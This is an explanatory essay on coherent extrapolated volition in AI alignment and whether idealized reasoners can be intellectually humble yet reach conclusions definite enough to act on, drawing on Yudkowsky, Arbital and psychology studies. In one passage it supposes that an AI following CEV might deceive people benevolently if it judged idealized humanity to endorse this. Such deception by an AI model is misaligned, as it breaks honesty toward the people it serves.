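# Intellectual humility and convergence in extrapolated volition

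## Extrapolated volition and its conflict with humility

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want if they knew more, thought better and were closer to the person they wish to be. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, it is proposed as what a very powerful AI should aim at. An AI that followed people's literal requests would also carry out their mistakes, and one given a fixed list of values would keep any errors its programmers made in the list. An AI guided by extrapolated volition would instead work out what people would want under better conditions for thinking, and act on that.

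Many who find the idea attractive add that the improved reasoners should be humble, aware that they may be wrong and willing to change their minds. This humility is in tension with the scheme's purpose of producing results definite enough to act on.

### Fred and the two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) introduced the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's usage, is for box B, because he wanted A only as the box with the diamond in it. A helper who gives him box A has not helped him, because he will find it empty and wish he had chosen B.

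Here the extrapolation is so short that nobody notices it, because Fred needs only one more fact to ask for B. Yudkowsky then asks a much harder question, which is what an extrapolated Fred would want the code of a safe superintelligence to look like. This Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, so he would first need years of education, new skills and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. The educated Freds in different "Everett branches" (the parallel histories that one interpretation of quantum mechanics describes) would probably write different AIs, and today's Fred might recognize none of these later Freds. Still, some of his present wishes are relevant. He does not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want anyone to build an AI that fills the solar system with paperclips.

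Anyone can check the answer to the diamond question by opening box B, but there is no comparable way to check the answer to the code question. Most of the trouble with extrapolated volition comes from cases like the code question.

### The 2004 formula

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act only where the extrapolated volitions of humankind agree. He put it in a single sentence, which he called poetic, and then explained it clause by clause:

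- "Knew more": the AI corrects for people's ignorance of fact, as with Fred's box.
- "Thought faster": people get more time and more mental power. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, after another week of thought, see and prefer a simpler way.
- "Were more the people we wished we were": the extrapolation follows people's wishes about their own character. Suppose Fred means to murder Steve out of hatred, yet believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the murder is no part of his volition.
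- "Had grown up farther together": the people in the AI's model talk to and influence one another, as real people do, instead of deciding everything alone.
- "Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges": where the AI cannot predict what humanity would choose, it leaves the options open and waits.
- "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere": the AI acts on wishes that reinforce one another across people, and it weighs their strength as well as their number.
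- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated": people's own wishes determine which of their desires the procedure takes into account.
- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted": the procedure can rewrite itself, or give way to something else, if people would want that.

Yudkowsky gave rough measures for some of these clauses, including "spread" for how unpredictable a volition is and "muddle" for how far it contradicts itself. He also meant CEV as a starting procedure that would first find out what procedure people would prefer instead.

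Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement in an online reference work on alignment, reduces the improvements to three: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control. The AI then does what most existing people would predictably agree on wanting if they were improved in these ways. For example, nearly everyone might object to an AI that turns them into paperclips, but they might never agree about pizza toppings, so the AI should leave them alone on that matter.

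Part of the appeal of extrapolation is political. Arbital suggests that people with different moral views might accept it before anyone knows what it will produce, just as two honest scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree to let experiment decide. Arbital does not recommend CEV for the first advanced AI, because the target is too complicated to get right on a first try.

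### Why the reasoners should be humble

None of the clauses mentions humility. It could enter if enough people wish to be humbler, but the formula does not guarantee this. Yudkowsky does show a good deal of humility as a designer in the 2004 text. He expects that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong, and he forbids the AI to force a confident answer out of a method that has proved inadequate. Humility in the *extrapolated people* is a further requirement, and a designer has two main reasons to want it.

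Greater intelligence does not guarantee better values. A person with a bad conviction who becomes much more intelligent may keep the conviction and get better at defending it. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI has become smarter without becoming correspondingly wiser. On its account, wisdom is for problems that calculation cannot settle because the values at stake share no common scale, nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, or the choice will change the preferences of the person who makes it. Such problems call for reasoning habits that the paper names perspectival metacognition, which include intellectual humility. The paper is an opinion article about present-day people and machines, and idealized reasoners might be different. But extrapolation is a problem of the third kind by design, since it changes the person who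 undergoes it.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the research group Forethought, argues that even if superintelligent assistants help people avoid every factual and conceptual mistake, those people may still reach very different moral views through reflection. If so, a designer cannot rely on removing errors to produce good values.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) makes a more formal case for keeping an agent's utility function, its numerical ranking of outcomes, open to disciplined revision. It treats the function as a hypothesis about what the agent values. An agent that maximizes a crude version of the function can shut itself off from outcomes that would have served its underlying values better. The argument assumes that reflection takes almost no time or resources. When reflection takes more, the agent also has to decide how much is enough.

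The other reason for humility is that a confident early error could become permanent. Arbital imagines ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence and tell it to pursue glorious deaths in battle, and asks whether people with more modern values would want to live with their own off-the-cuff definitions a million years later. Yudkowsky raises a similar worry about schemes that grant every individual their own extrapolated wish from the outset. The programmers would have to write the rules for how those wishes interact, and any mistakes in the rules would be "enshrined forever". CEV moves the decision from the programmers to the extrapolated people, but the danger remains. If those people become certain too early and the AI acts on their certainty, the result may be as hard to undo as the Greeks' instruction.

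### Three claims that are hard to hold together

The conflict between humility and extrapolated volition comes down to three claims:

1. The idealized reasoners must stay open to revising their conclusions.
2. The scheme needs conclusions definite enough to act on.
3. The reasoners' reflection is the only source of those conclusions.

The argument just given for humility is also the argument for openness. Definiteness matters because an AI has to do one thing rather than another. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor describes an idealized setting for moral reflection that ends when the person hands an AI assistant a precise specification of values. Yudkowsky requires less precision. His AI extrapolates a range of possibilities and looks for measures acceptable across the range, perhaps only a few forms of emergency aid, but it still has to be able to tell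 aid from harm.

Yudkowsky is explicit that reflection is the AI's only source. The AI can learn what counts as "wiser" or as a "better goal" only by consulting people's own judgment and extending it. *Position* (2026) criticizes this feature, calling CEV "volitional all the way down" because the standard of correctness is still what humanity would want, which means the designer has to solve the entire extrapolation problem before they can use the standard.

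Giving up any one of the claims eases the conflict. *Position* drops the claim that everything must come from reflection, and sets minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even extrapolated wishes cannot override. An AI held to these standards would not deceive people even if it concluded that idealized humanity endorses some benevolent deception, whereas an AI that followed CEV would. *Positive Alignment* (2026) relaxes the demand for a definite result. It does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint, and aims for a messier, changing collection of human goals. A designer could instead limit openness by letting the reasoners settle a question at some point and defend their answer from then on. Gloor thinks any reflection that has an outcome must eventually move in this direction, because a person who never forms convictions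 never reaches a result.

The three claims are logically consistent. A physicist can use the accepted mass of the electron every day and remain willing to revise it. But the physicist has measurements, which are independent of anyone's reflection and show when a revision is due. In extrapolated volition, the same reflection has to supply both the conclusion and the grounds for trusting it. This makes humility harder to accommodate than in physics, though perhaps not impossible.

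### Three senses of convergence

Whether humble reasoners can deliver definite results depends on whether their reflection converges, and people use "converges" to mean several things. One moral question can illustrate the differences: is it good to create additional happy lives, apart from any benefit to people who already exist?

Philosophers dispute whether adding happy lives makes the world better. On many theories, it does, provided the lives are happy enough. Forethought observes that people who do not exist cannot complain about it, so no aggrieved group will ever press society to settle the question. It also considers what follows under total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. If the fertility rate in the United States had never fallen below four children per woman, the country would now have over a billion people, and on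 that view the smaller actual population is arguably an enormous loss. Someone who sees no value in extra happy lives as such would not count the missing people as a loss.

Suppose that a reasoner, Maya, takes up the question with a credence of 0.6 that creating such lives is good. A credence is a degree of belief, given as a probability between 0 and 1, so Maya thinks the claim somewhat more likely true than false. (There has to be something for her to be right or wrong about. A moral realist, who holds that moral truths do not depend on anyone's opinion, will say it is the moral truth. Gloor, who doubts realism, suggests that it is what Maya herself would value if she were perfectly wise and informed.)

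*Settling* concerns Maya alone. Her credence rises to 0.8 when she hears a strong argument, drops to 0.5 when she meets a counterexample, and after much more reading stays close to 0.7 whatever she hears next. Her view has then settled, meaning it has stopped changing in ways that matter for action, although she is still uncertain. If her credence had kept swinging between 0.2 and 0.8 with each new argument, an AI that consulted her would get different instructions on different days.

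A different test is whether Maya's reflection ends in the same place each time she starts again from the same point but reads the same books in a different order. Gloor proposes experiments of this kind, in which one copy of a person reads the moral philosophers Derek Parfit or Peter Singer before the blog LessWrong and another copy reads them after it. If one Maya settles at 0.95 and another at 0.1, there is no single answer to what Maya would conclude. Gloor calls such values under-defined, meaning that even complete knowledge of the person yields no uniquely correct account of what they value. The term also covers someone who remains permanently uncertain about what to value, so a Maya who stays at 0.7 forever could have a settled credence but under-defined values.

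*Agreement* compares the extrapolated volitions of different people. Suppose every run of Maya's reflection ends near 0.95 and every run of her neighbor Tomas's ends near 0.05. Each then has a clear extrapolated volition. An AI that served only Maya could act on hers, but CEV would have no agreement between the two to act on. Even if they did agree, that would not show they were right. Forethought points out that values can converge on a mistaken view, and that people raised on modern values will naturally see a trend toward those values as progress.

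Humility may hinder some of these kinds of convergence and help others. A reasoner with few fixed convictions could take longer to settle on a view and be more easily swayed by the order of the arguments, but could also be more willing to learn from a neighbor who disagrees.

Anyone specifying or judging an extrapolation procedure first needs to define what humility demands, since a duty to admit possible error is much weaker than a duty never to close a question. Next, they need to define the output and say how settled it must be before the AI acts. They can then test whether humble reasoners reach settled views, whether repeated runs give the same output, and whether different people agree. If the reasoners fall short, the designer has to choose between letting the AI act on credences shown to be trustworthy and having it suspend judgment while the inquiry continues.

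## Choosing what humility requires of the reasoner

Suppose an AI asks Maya whether it is good to create additional happy lives, and her credence has settled at 0.7. Whether she answers may depend on the kind of humility she has. A designer who asks for "humble" reasoners without specifying which kind may get reasoners who answer every such question or none.

### Five readings, from weak to strong

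| Reading | What Maya does when asked | Does it prevent a definite answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of one's limits | Answers yes, and adds that she may be wrong | No |
| Calibrated credences | Reports 0.7, the level at which her claims turn out true 70% of the time | No, but the answer is a probability, and the AI needs a rule for acting on it |
| Standing disposition to revise | Reports 0.7, and reopens the question if she meets a new argument | It prevents a final answer, though not a current one |
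| Deference to others who disagree | Moves her credence toward those of people who know as much as she does, or more | Not by itself, though it may change the answer |
| Suspension of judgment | Takes no side, and usually goes on inquiring | Yes, for as long as it lasts |

Awareness is the easiest requirement to satisfy. Whitcomb and colleagues proposed in 2017 that humble people "own" their intellectual limitations. They keep their limitations in mind, accept them, and accept that these limitations cause some of their failures. *Too humble for words*, a philosophical paper on whether there is too much humility around, calls this account perhaps the most influential. Maya might know that she is bad at imagining very large populations, and blame this weakness when she misjudges an argument about them. But she could own all her limitations and still keep her credence at 0.99.

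Calibration is stricter because it governs how confident she may be. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, a review of research on how people judge their own thinking, gives the example of someone who believes she got 75% of the items on a memory test right. She is calibrated if she did get 75% right. Underconfidence is also an error, so Maya would be less humble on this reading if she said 0.5 out of modesty. Philosophers who define humility this way, such as Church and Hazlett, describe it as fitting one's attitudes to the evidence. That standard is easier to apply to value questions than a calibration score, since nobody has an answer key for them.

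A disposition to revise her views concerns what Maya would do tomorrow, and she can have it however confident she is now. It threatens definite answers only if it requires her to reopen questions without a new reason, because the AI could then never rely on her latest answer.

Deference can reverse a person's answer rather than leave her without one. If Maya's neighbor Tomas has read as much as she has and holds a credence of 0.1, and she gives his view the same weight as her own, her credence drops to 0.4 and she now thinks the claim is probably false. Hazlett suggests a milder response to disagreement with an equal, keeping the belief but giving up the further belief that it is correct. If Maya did this, an AI that asked her only about happy lives would get the same answer as before.

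Suspension is the only one of the five that in itself rules out a definite answer. It may well be the right response to some questions. But if a designer required a humble reasoner to suspend judgment as a general rule, the scheme would give no answer to the very questions people wanted an idealized reasoner to answer.

### What psychologists measure

Psychologists have mostly studied intellectual humility as awareness of one's own limits. Their definitions differ, but nearly all include recognizing that one's knowledge has gaps and that one's beliefs may be wrong. Some researchers stop there, while others add valuing other people's ideas, admitting mistakes openly, or wanting the truth for its own sake. Many philosophers place humility between arrogance and diffidence, so a person can also fail by trusting their own beliefs too little.

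Researchers usually measure intellectual humility by asking people to rate themselves. A general questionnaire asks how far they accept that their beliefs may be wrong, and narrower ones ask about a single topic, such as gun control, or about a recent disagreement. A few researchers observe behavior instead, such as by counting how often a player passes a question to someone who knows more. General self-ratings agree only modestly with ratings by acquaintances, and people who like to look good tend to score higher. In *Navigating the Unknown*, a review of research on wisdom, Grossmann and Weststrate also stress the limits of general self-ratings and point to progress in assessing people in particular situations.

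A single score can hide differences between the parts of humility. PsyPost's *Two forms of intellectual humility have opposite links to mental health* (2026) describes research that separates metacognitive humility, about one's own thinking, from interpersonal humility, about dealings with others. In preliminary data from 596 college students and 527 adults, interpersonal humility was associated with fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety, but metacognitive humility was not. Although mental health is a side issue for extrapolation, the distinction is relevant because a designer who selected simulated reasoners by their total score might get some who listen politely to others but never doubt their own thinking.

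### Are humble people better calibrated, and do they change their minds?

Some evidence suggests that humble people judge themselves more accurately. In *The humble estimate*, Teo, Lim and Tong (2023) gave 258 people a logical reasoning task and asked them to estimate their score and how they ranked against others, then repeated the exercise with 214 people and a test of English fluency. Participants in both samples tended to overestimate themselves, but the humbler ones made more accurate estimates.

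*Intellectual Humility Links to Metacognitive Ability* looked at a more contested subject, renewable energy. Its 999 American participants read summaries of invented studies, chose between two interpretations of each, and said how confident they were. Humbler people chose correctly more often, and their confidence tracked more closely whether they were right. They were no less confident overall, which suggests that humility need not mean timidity. But these results are not quite evidence of calibration. Someone who is 99% confident whenever she is right and 90% confident whenever she is wrong separates her right answers from her wrong ones perfectly, yet if half her answers are wrong, she is badly overconfident. The paper also notes that earlier tests of the link between humility and the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones gave inconsistent results.

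Prike, Holloway and Ecker (2024), in *Intellectual humility is associated with greater misinformation discernment and metacognitive insight*, found that humbler people were better at telling true news headlines from false ones and had better insight into their own accuracy. Humility was not associated with a general bias toward caution, meaning a tendency to call headlines false or withhold a response regardless of whether the headlines were true. However, withholding an answer about a headline is only a rough stand-in for indecision about values.

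The evidence that humility helps people change their minds is weaker. Gollwitzer, Bao and Oettingen (2024), in *Intellectual humility as a tool to combat false beliefs*, ran two studies with 884 people in all. In one, 495 people who had not rejected the claim that common childhood vaccines can be unsafe answered ten questions about vaccines on a scale from 0 to 100. They could then open up to five short texts on the benefits of vaccines before answering the same questions again. The other study used the same design for the belief that the 2020 US presidential election was rigged, and checked again after two months. Humbler people explored more of the opposing information, and people who explored more of it moved further from the false belief. But humility did not directly predict how far people moved, although the vaccine study had about a 95% chance of detecting an effect as small as 1.7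 points on the scale for each point of humility. The evidence for an indirect effect, through exploring more information, is also not very strong. That effect fell short of statistical significance among the first 179 participants in the vaccine study, and the researchers then recruited more people and corrected their analysis for having done so.

If humility helps mainly by getting people to look at opposing information, much of that help is redundant in an extrapolation scheme where everyone already "knows more", because the AI supplies the information to the arrogant and the humble alike. The designer then needs a reasoner who responds well to the information, and these studies provide little direct evidence that humility helps with that.

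Findings are mixed on whether intellectually humble people hold weaker political convictions. Chukwudebe, Manalili and colleagues (2025) cite research by Koetke and Schumann in which humility had no significant correlation with the strength of political belief. Michael Hannon and Ian James Kidd (2024), in *Is Intellectual Humility Compatible with Political Conviction?*, report a similar result from Porter and Schumann. But they also report that Bowes and colleagues, who had people rate the strength of their political beliefs from 0 to 100, found that those who were humbler about politics held weaker and less certain beliefs. The questionnaires may explain part of the difference. Asking people whether their political views might be wrong is close to asking how certain they are, so some negative correlation is to be expected.

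### Wise reasoning that aims at clarity

Johnson and colleagues treat humility as one of six habits that make up perspectival metacognition. The others are deferring to expertise, imagining different ways things could go, noticing what is distinctive about a situation, seeking other perspectives, and balancing them. These habits form the upper level of a two-level account of wisdom. The lower level consists of strategies that propose what to do, such as a rule of thumb ("avoid the worst case"), a story about how events will probably unfold, or a formal calculation. These strategies often conflict, and the upper-level habits help a person find missing information, choose between strategies, and check that the result makes sense.

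One of their examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who realizes that she does not understand a patient's symptoms. She asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better, considers whether the patient's unusual circumstances limit the value of the colleague's expertise, and then adopts his view. She is humble throughout and ends with a view she can act on.

Humility conflicts most sharply with the need for definite results when it takes the form of perspectival metacognition, because this changes the goal of reasoning. According to Johnson and colleagues, the goal becomes to understand the situation as clearly as possible, by evaluating and coordinating competing interpretations, rather than to find a single "correct" answer. Calibration limits how confident Maya may be in an answer, and a disposition to revise limits how long she may keep it, but both still have her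 looking for an answer. If she is looking for clarity, she can succeed without one. She could understand which moral theories favor creating happy lives, what each theory has to give up, whose interests each might neglect and why thoughtful people disagree, and still have no view on whether to create them. She would have reasoned wisely but given the AI no answer to act on.

Daphne avoids the problem because understanding one patient clearly usually narrows down the treatment. An AI could likewise consult its reasoners case by case, and for small decisions that might be enough. But some decisions, such as how large the future population should be, are themselves the disputed questions. Understanding the situation clearly then includes recognizing that the perspectives conflict.

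Johnson and colleagues do not regard the missing answer as a defect. People disagree about whether to raise average human wellbeing, raise its sum or care for the whole biosphere, and values have changed a great deal even in recent history. An AI aligned with today's values might therefore entrench them. They propose aligning AI with wise strategies rather than with the "right" values, and letting values keep evolving, with the help of institutions, toward a shared reflective equilibrium. People reach this state by adjusting their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit. Johnson and colleagues thus hope for a kind of convergence, but they expect it to come from a society over time, whereas an extrapolation scheme has to get it from a model of people's reflection before the AI acts.

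One strategy they mention does give a definite output, which is that an AI biased toward inaction would refrain from any action that risks harm according to any one of several human norms, which may conflict. This is less neutral than it looks on Maya's question. If one norm treats a more crowded world as a harm, the AI creates no extra lives, and the people who see no value in those lives get their way without having won the argument. A designer who replaces values with strategies still has to justify the strategies, partly on moral grounds.

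Whether this kind of reasoning leads to wise conduct is also uncertain. Glück (2020), in *The Important Difference Between Psychologists’ Labs and Real Life*, agrees that morally grounded perspectival metacognition is at the core of wisdom. But she thinks the model describes wise reasoning, especially in the laboratory, and leaves out the emotional abilities people need in their own conflicts. She reports that she can respond wisely to someone else's problem and still sometimes yell and slam doors, or want to. Questioning one's own views can be painful when they are part of one's identity. Extrapolation involves reconsidering such views, so a designer who tested humility only on invented problems could overestimate how humble people would be about them.

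### Do wise reasoners end up doing the same thing?

If people who reason this way tended to act alike, the lack of a single correct answer would matter less. *Wisdom and Prosocial Behavior* (Andor, Grossmann and colleagues, 2024) provides some relevant data from a survey of 13,500 people in nine European countries. Each participant divided €100 between themselves and atmosfair, a climate charity raising money for village power grids in developing countries. The researchers carried out the decisions of a random 1% of the sample, so the choice had real stakes.

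The researchers measured wise reasoning in two ways. One group of 3,527 people recalled a recent difficult situation with a friend or relative and rated how they had thought about it, including how far they had double-checked whether their own opinion might be incorrect. About 8,000 people rated their thinking during the donation decision itself. Donations were larger by 0.078 standard deviations for each standard deviation of wise reasoning on the first measure, and by 0.128 on the second. Wiser reasoners also reported more volunteering, more blood donation and better compliance with pandemic rules, and the pattern was broadly similar across the nine countries.

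Wiser reasoners tended to give more, but this does not show that they agreed on how much to give. The two measures of wise reasoning explained only 0.6% and 1.6% of the variation in donations that gender, age, education and income left unexplained, so knowing how wisely a participant had reasoned would hardly have helped to predict the amount. Those four factors together explained about as little. The results also concern averages, and wise reasoners could give more on average while still differing among themselves as much as everyone else. Testing for agreement would require comparing the spread of donations among high and low scorers.

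The researchers also tried to make people reason more wisely. Just before the donation decision, some participants imagined, from an observer's perspective, how electricity would change villagers' lives. This raised wise reasoning about the donation by 0.06 to 0.07 standard deviations compared with the control group, but it did not raise donations. Andor and colleagues infer that the link between wise reasoning and donations comes mainly from stable traits. If they are right, giving a simulated reasoner wise habits would not be enough to produce the conduct that usually accompanies them. But the experiment was unlikely to detect an effect on donations even if there was one. If wise reasoning caused the whole association, a rise of 0.07 would increase donations by only about 0.009 standard deviations (0.07 × 0.128), about a third of the standard error of the comparison.

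*Wisdom to give*, a later preprint on the survey, describes the effect as "calibration" of prosocial behavior, meaning that the behavior is fitted to circumstances. In an exploratory analysis, the link between perspectival metacognition and prosocial behavior was strongest among people with more income and education, and among those who included strangers in their sense of self. This suggests that wise reasoning helps people act in ways that fit their situations more than it leads everyone to the same act, and that its habits work on concerns people already have. If Maya cares about strangers and Tomas cares mainly about his family, both could reason equally wisely and still give the AI different instructions.

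### Holding a view firmly and being ready to drop it

Most philosophers and psychologists who write on intellectual humility think that reasoners can have enough of it to be useful and still keep their convictions. Hannon and Kidd call this the standard view. They quote Duncan Pritchard, who holds that humility is "entirely compatible with sticking to one's guns" when a person has relevant expertise or has thought about the matter enough, though not with always doing so.

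A small calculation supports the standard view. Suppose Maya's credence in a claim is 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1 in its favor. She then finds an objection that she would be 20 times as likely to find if the claim were false as if it were true. If she updates by the rules of probability, her odds fall to 19 to 20 and her credence to about 0.49. She held the view firmly, yet one good objection was enough to make her drop it. A dogmatist could also have started at 0.95 and stayed there after finding the same objection. The two differ in how they respond to the objection, which could not have been inferred from their initial credences.

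This combination has a limit, though. If Maya expects to revise her view rationally, she can't consistently be 95% sure of it and also expect to change her mind. Her present credence should equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Otherwise she already has a reason to change it. At 0.95, she can therefore allow at most a one-in-ten chance that reflection will bring her down to 0.5 or lower, because a bigger chance would pull the average below 0.95 even if she became certain in every other case.

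Hannon and Kidd accept that humility and conviction are compatible in principle, but they doubt whether humble people will keep their convictions in practice. They describe three ways of losing them. Humble people seek out opposing views, and the political scientist Diana Mutz found that people with politically mixed social networks take less part in politics. Humble people may also empathize more with opponents, which can incline them toward the opponents' view. Lastly, they try to match their confidence to the evidence, and on most political questions the evidence does not justify much confidence. The issues are very complex, and when a person's opinions on unrelated matters, such as gun control and the minimum wage, all match one party's, party loyalty has probably shaped some of them.

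Only the last of these is a serious problem for idealized reasoners. Mutz attributes the withdrawal from politics mainly to people's reluctance to take sides among their friends. Such people may keep quiet but believe as strongly as before. An AI that extrapolates what they want, instead of observing what they do in public, could still detect their convictions. Empathy does not require agreement, since one can understand why a colleague is angry without thinking she should be.

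The argument from evidence is harder to answer. Idealized reasoners would know more, so complexity would trouble them less, and they could discount opinions they had adopted from a political party. They might well be entitled to more confidence on ordinary policy questions than people are today. But the question about happy lives would probably remain difficult even if they knew all the facts. If so, a calibrated Maya would have no firm conviction about it. A less humble Maya might have one without having better grounds for it, and the AI would then be acting on unsupported confidence.

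It therefore makes sense to require calibrated credences and a disposition to revise them when new reasons appear. Awareness of fallibility is too weak on its own, because a reasoner can admit that she is fallible and still keep a credence of 0.99 whatever she hears. A calibrated reasoner should defer or suspend judgment when the case calls for it, for example when somebody else knows more, rather than as a standing duty. The specification should also state that the reasoners' task is both to understand the question and to answer it. Otherwise a designer who borrows the psychologists' idea of wisdom may get reasoners who describe every side of a dispute clearly but never say how likely they think each side is to be right.

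## Deciding how settled the result must be

Maya's credence that creating happy lives is good has settled at 0.7. An AI that consults her still needs one rule for deciding whether 0.7 is high enough to act on and another for combining her answer with everyone else's. Yudkowsky drafted such rules in 2004. He called their quantities ad hoc and expected to replace them, but the rules are specific enough to show how an extrapolation scheme might treat a humble person.

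### Spread, muddle and distance

Spread measures how unpredictable an extrapolated volition is. There is no spread if the AI can predict with a clear yes or no whether someone will want a banana tomorrow. A 30% chance of yes means there is some spread, whether the answer depends on quantum events, on facts the AI lacks or on a computation too long to run. When someone has not decided what kind of person to become, the many choices that follow from that decision are also hard to predict. The wish to be better can reduce spread. Yudkowsky imagines someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City who would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

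Muddle measures self-contradiction. A person is muddled about bananas if they would not want a banana after getting one, but would complain about not getting one.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At short distance, Fred would agree as soon as someone explained it, as he would about box B. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument, after which the conclusion would seem obvious. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible rather than outrageous.

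None of these measures captures Maya's own uncertainty. Spread is the AI's uncertainty about her, so if the AI is sure that her credence will end at 0.7, the spread is zero even though she is still unsure. Her doubt doesn't make her muddled either, because she can doubt a claim without contradicting herself. A dogmatist may well be more muddled than she is. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet he would be indignant to find box A empty. If Fred were humbler, he would have told his helper in advance what to do if his guess was wrong, which would have made his volition clearer.

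The same distinction applies to whole populations. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition in a perfect extrapolation. The 99% is the AI's confidence in its prediction, and about 80% is the level of agreement it predicts. A designer has to set a minimum for each. He thinks the AI might predict some of humanity's shared wishes much more reliably than any individual's, much as an insurer can predict the number of house fires in a city without knowing which houses will burn.

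### How much agreement the AI needs before it acts

In the 2004 rules, extrapolated volitions cohere when many of them strongly agree, have little spread or muddle on the matter in question, and face no strong disagreement. Coherence rises as more people actively agree, and as they support their wishes with stronger emotions or "more settled philosophy". It falls as more people actively disagree, although muddled opposition counts for less. A weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%.

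How much coherence the AI needs depends on what it would do. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing something about, and an action needs more agreement the more of the future it would close off. A ban on turning the solar system into paperclips rules out only a small range of possible futures, so a modest consensus is enough. Steering humanity into a small range of futures rules out nearly all the others, so it needs far more agreement. On Maya's question, a rule against creating people for lives of misery would need less agreement than a program to fill the galaxy with happy people.

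Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with an 80% probability that humanity's unimaginably distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He doubts that this would justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but thinks it probably would justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Distance and spread should weaken an instruction to do something much faster than an instruction not to. This makes sense when a mistaken "no" does little harm, such as leaving a few surplus cheesecakes, but some refusals do serious harm, for instance when people urgently need help.

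Where humanity's course depends on decisions it has not yet made, the AI leaves the options open. If spread and muddle make the whole extrapolation too chaotic, the AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or carries out a controlled shutdown. Yudkowsky requires that the attempt "fail visibly and safely". The failure must be visible because an AI that averaged away the contradictions and returned a confident answer would look, from outside, like one that had found real agreement.

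Yudkowsky withdrew some of these rules from the initial design in the same paper. He had confused a procedure for asking humanity what it wants with a pleasant world for humanity to live in. If every large change needs broad agreement, people may never agree widely enough to replace the programmers' first procedure with a much better one. A rule requiring compromise is especially hard to remove, because removing it also requires compromise. He therefore reclassified the rules about coherence and influence as features of a possible future society. They could still be part of the starting procedure, but only if they did not make it hard to replace in this way.

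The drawback of this change is that the rules demanding more agreement for larger steps might no longer apply to the extrapolated people's first major decision, which is what should replace the starting procedure. That decision may be the hardest one to undo. Yudkowsky suggests that agreement of around 80%, predicted with 99% confidence, might be enough for writing the successor. Humble people might well ask for a cautious successor, but the AI has to count their answers by a rule they haven't yet chosen.

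### How a tentative view loses weight

If more settled philosophy adds to coherence, a view held tentatively counts for less. Yudkowsky gives no numbers for the strength of a wish, so the weights here are invented. Sixty people have a muddled preference for a plan, weighted at 0.1 each, for a total of 6. Ten people firmly oppose it, at 0.8 each, for a total of 8, so the plan fails. The ten then become humbler and study the best case for the plan. They still oppose it, but with more doubt, so their weight drops to 0.5 each and their total to 5. The plan now goes ahead, although nobody has changed sides and the sixty are as muddled as before.

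The reversal happens because some people have become humbler than others. A fall from 0.8 to 0.5 is a cut of three eighths. If everyone had taken the same cut, the sixty would have 0.0625 each, or 3.75 in total, which is still less than 5. Since people differ in humility, a scheme that weights wishes this way will tend to favor those who doubt themselves least.

The discount could be defended as deliberate caution when a person wants the AI to do something, since they may soon drop a tentative wish and regret that the AI acted on it at full strength. In the example, however, the ten were objecting, so discounting their objection made the AI quicker to act. A cautious rule would discount tentative objections less than tentative requests, in line with Yudkowsky's view that a "no" should lose force more slowly than a "yes". If only half of the drop from 0.8 to 0.5 counted against the objectors,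 they would have 0.65 each, or 6.5 in total, and would still block the plan.

The rule is also ambiguous about what "settled" means. A philosophy may be settled because it has stopped changing, or because its owner has no doubts left. Maya's credence of 0.7 has stopped changing, but she still has plenty of doubt. The weights should depend on stability, because if they depended on felt certainty, an overconfident person would have more influence than someone else with the same evidence. Maya's credence already reflects her doubt, so a further discount for being tentative would count that doubt twice.

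Strength of concern should be measured separately from certainty. A father may be very unsure whether a treatment will help his daughter and still care more about her recovery than about anything else. An AI that read his uncertainty as weak concern would misunderstand what he wants. These changes would bring the discount much closer to the caution Yudkowsky intended. Without them, it is a flaw in any scheme that asks its reasoners to be humble.

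### What to do when the wishes do not cohere

Yudkowsky later wrote on Arbital that the AI should ignore the places where people's wishes fail to cohere, but that the designer should suspect the method if those wishes don't cohere anywhere. Disagreement about pizza toppings therefore doesn't show that the procedure has failed. But if the procedure finds no coherent sense in which people want to avoid becoming paperclips, its definition of wanting is probably wrong.

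Ignoring a disagreement works well for toppings because each person can have a different one, but it works less well for outcomes everyone shares. The future will contain some number of people whatever the AI does, and its other actions will affect that number even if it ignores the dispute between Maya and Tomas.

People who suspect the method are also tempted to keep changing it until it gives an answer they like. In 2004 Yudkowsky allowed a small search, in which the AI could vary how far it extrapolated and try two orders of evaluation. The AI could search only for coherence, had to accept a good enough result rather than seek the best one, and could not force agreement where there was none. A "Last Judge", a person who sees the outcome and can only approve or reject it, would then check that it made sense. Arbital warns that if someone tried a dozen definitions, the one that finally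 passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Scientists face a similar danger when they run many analyses and report the one that worked.

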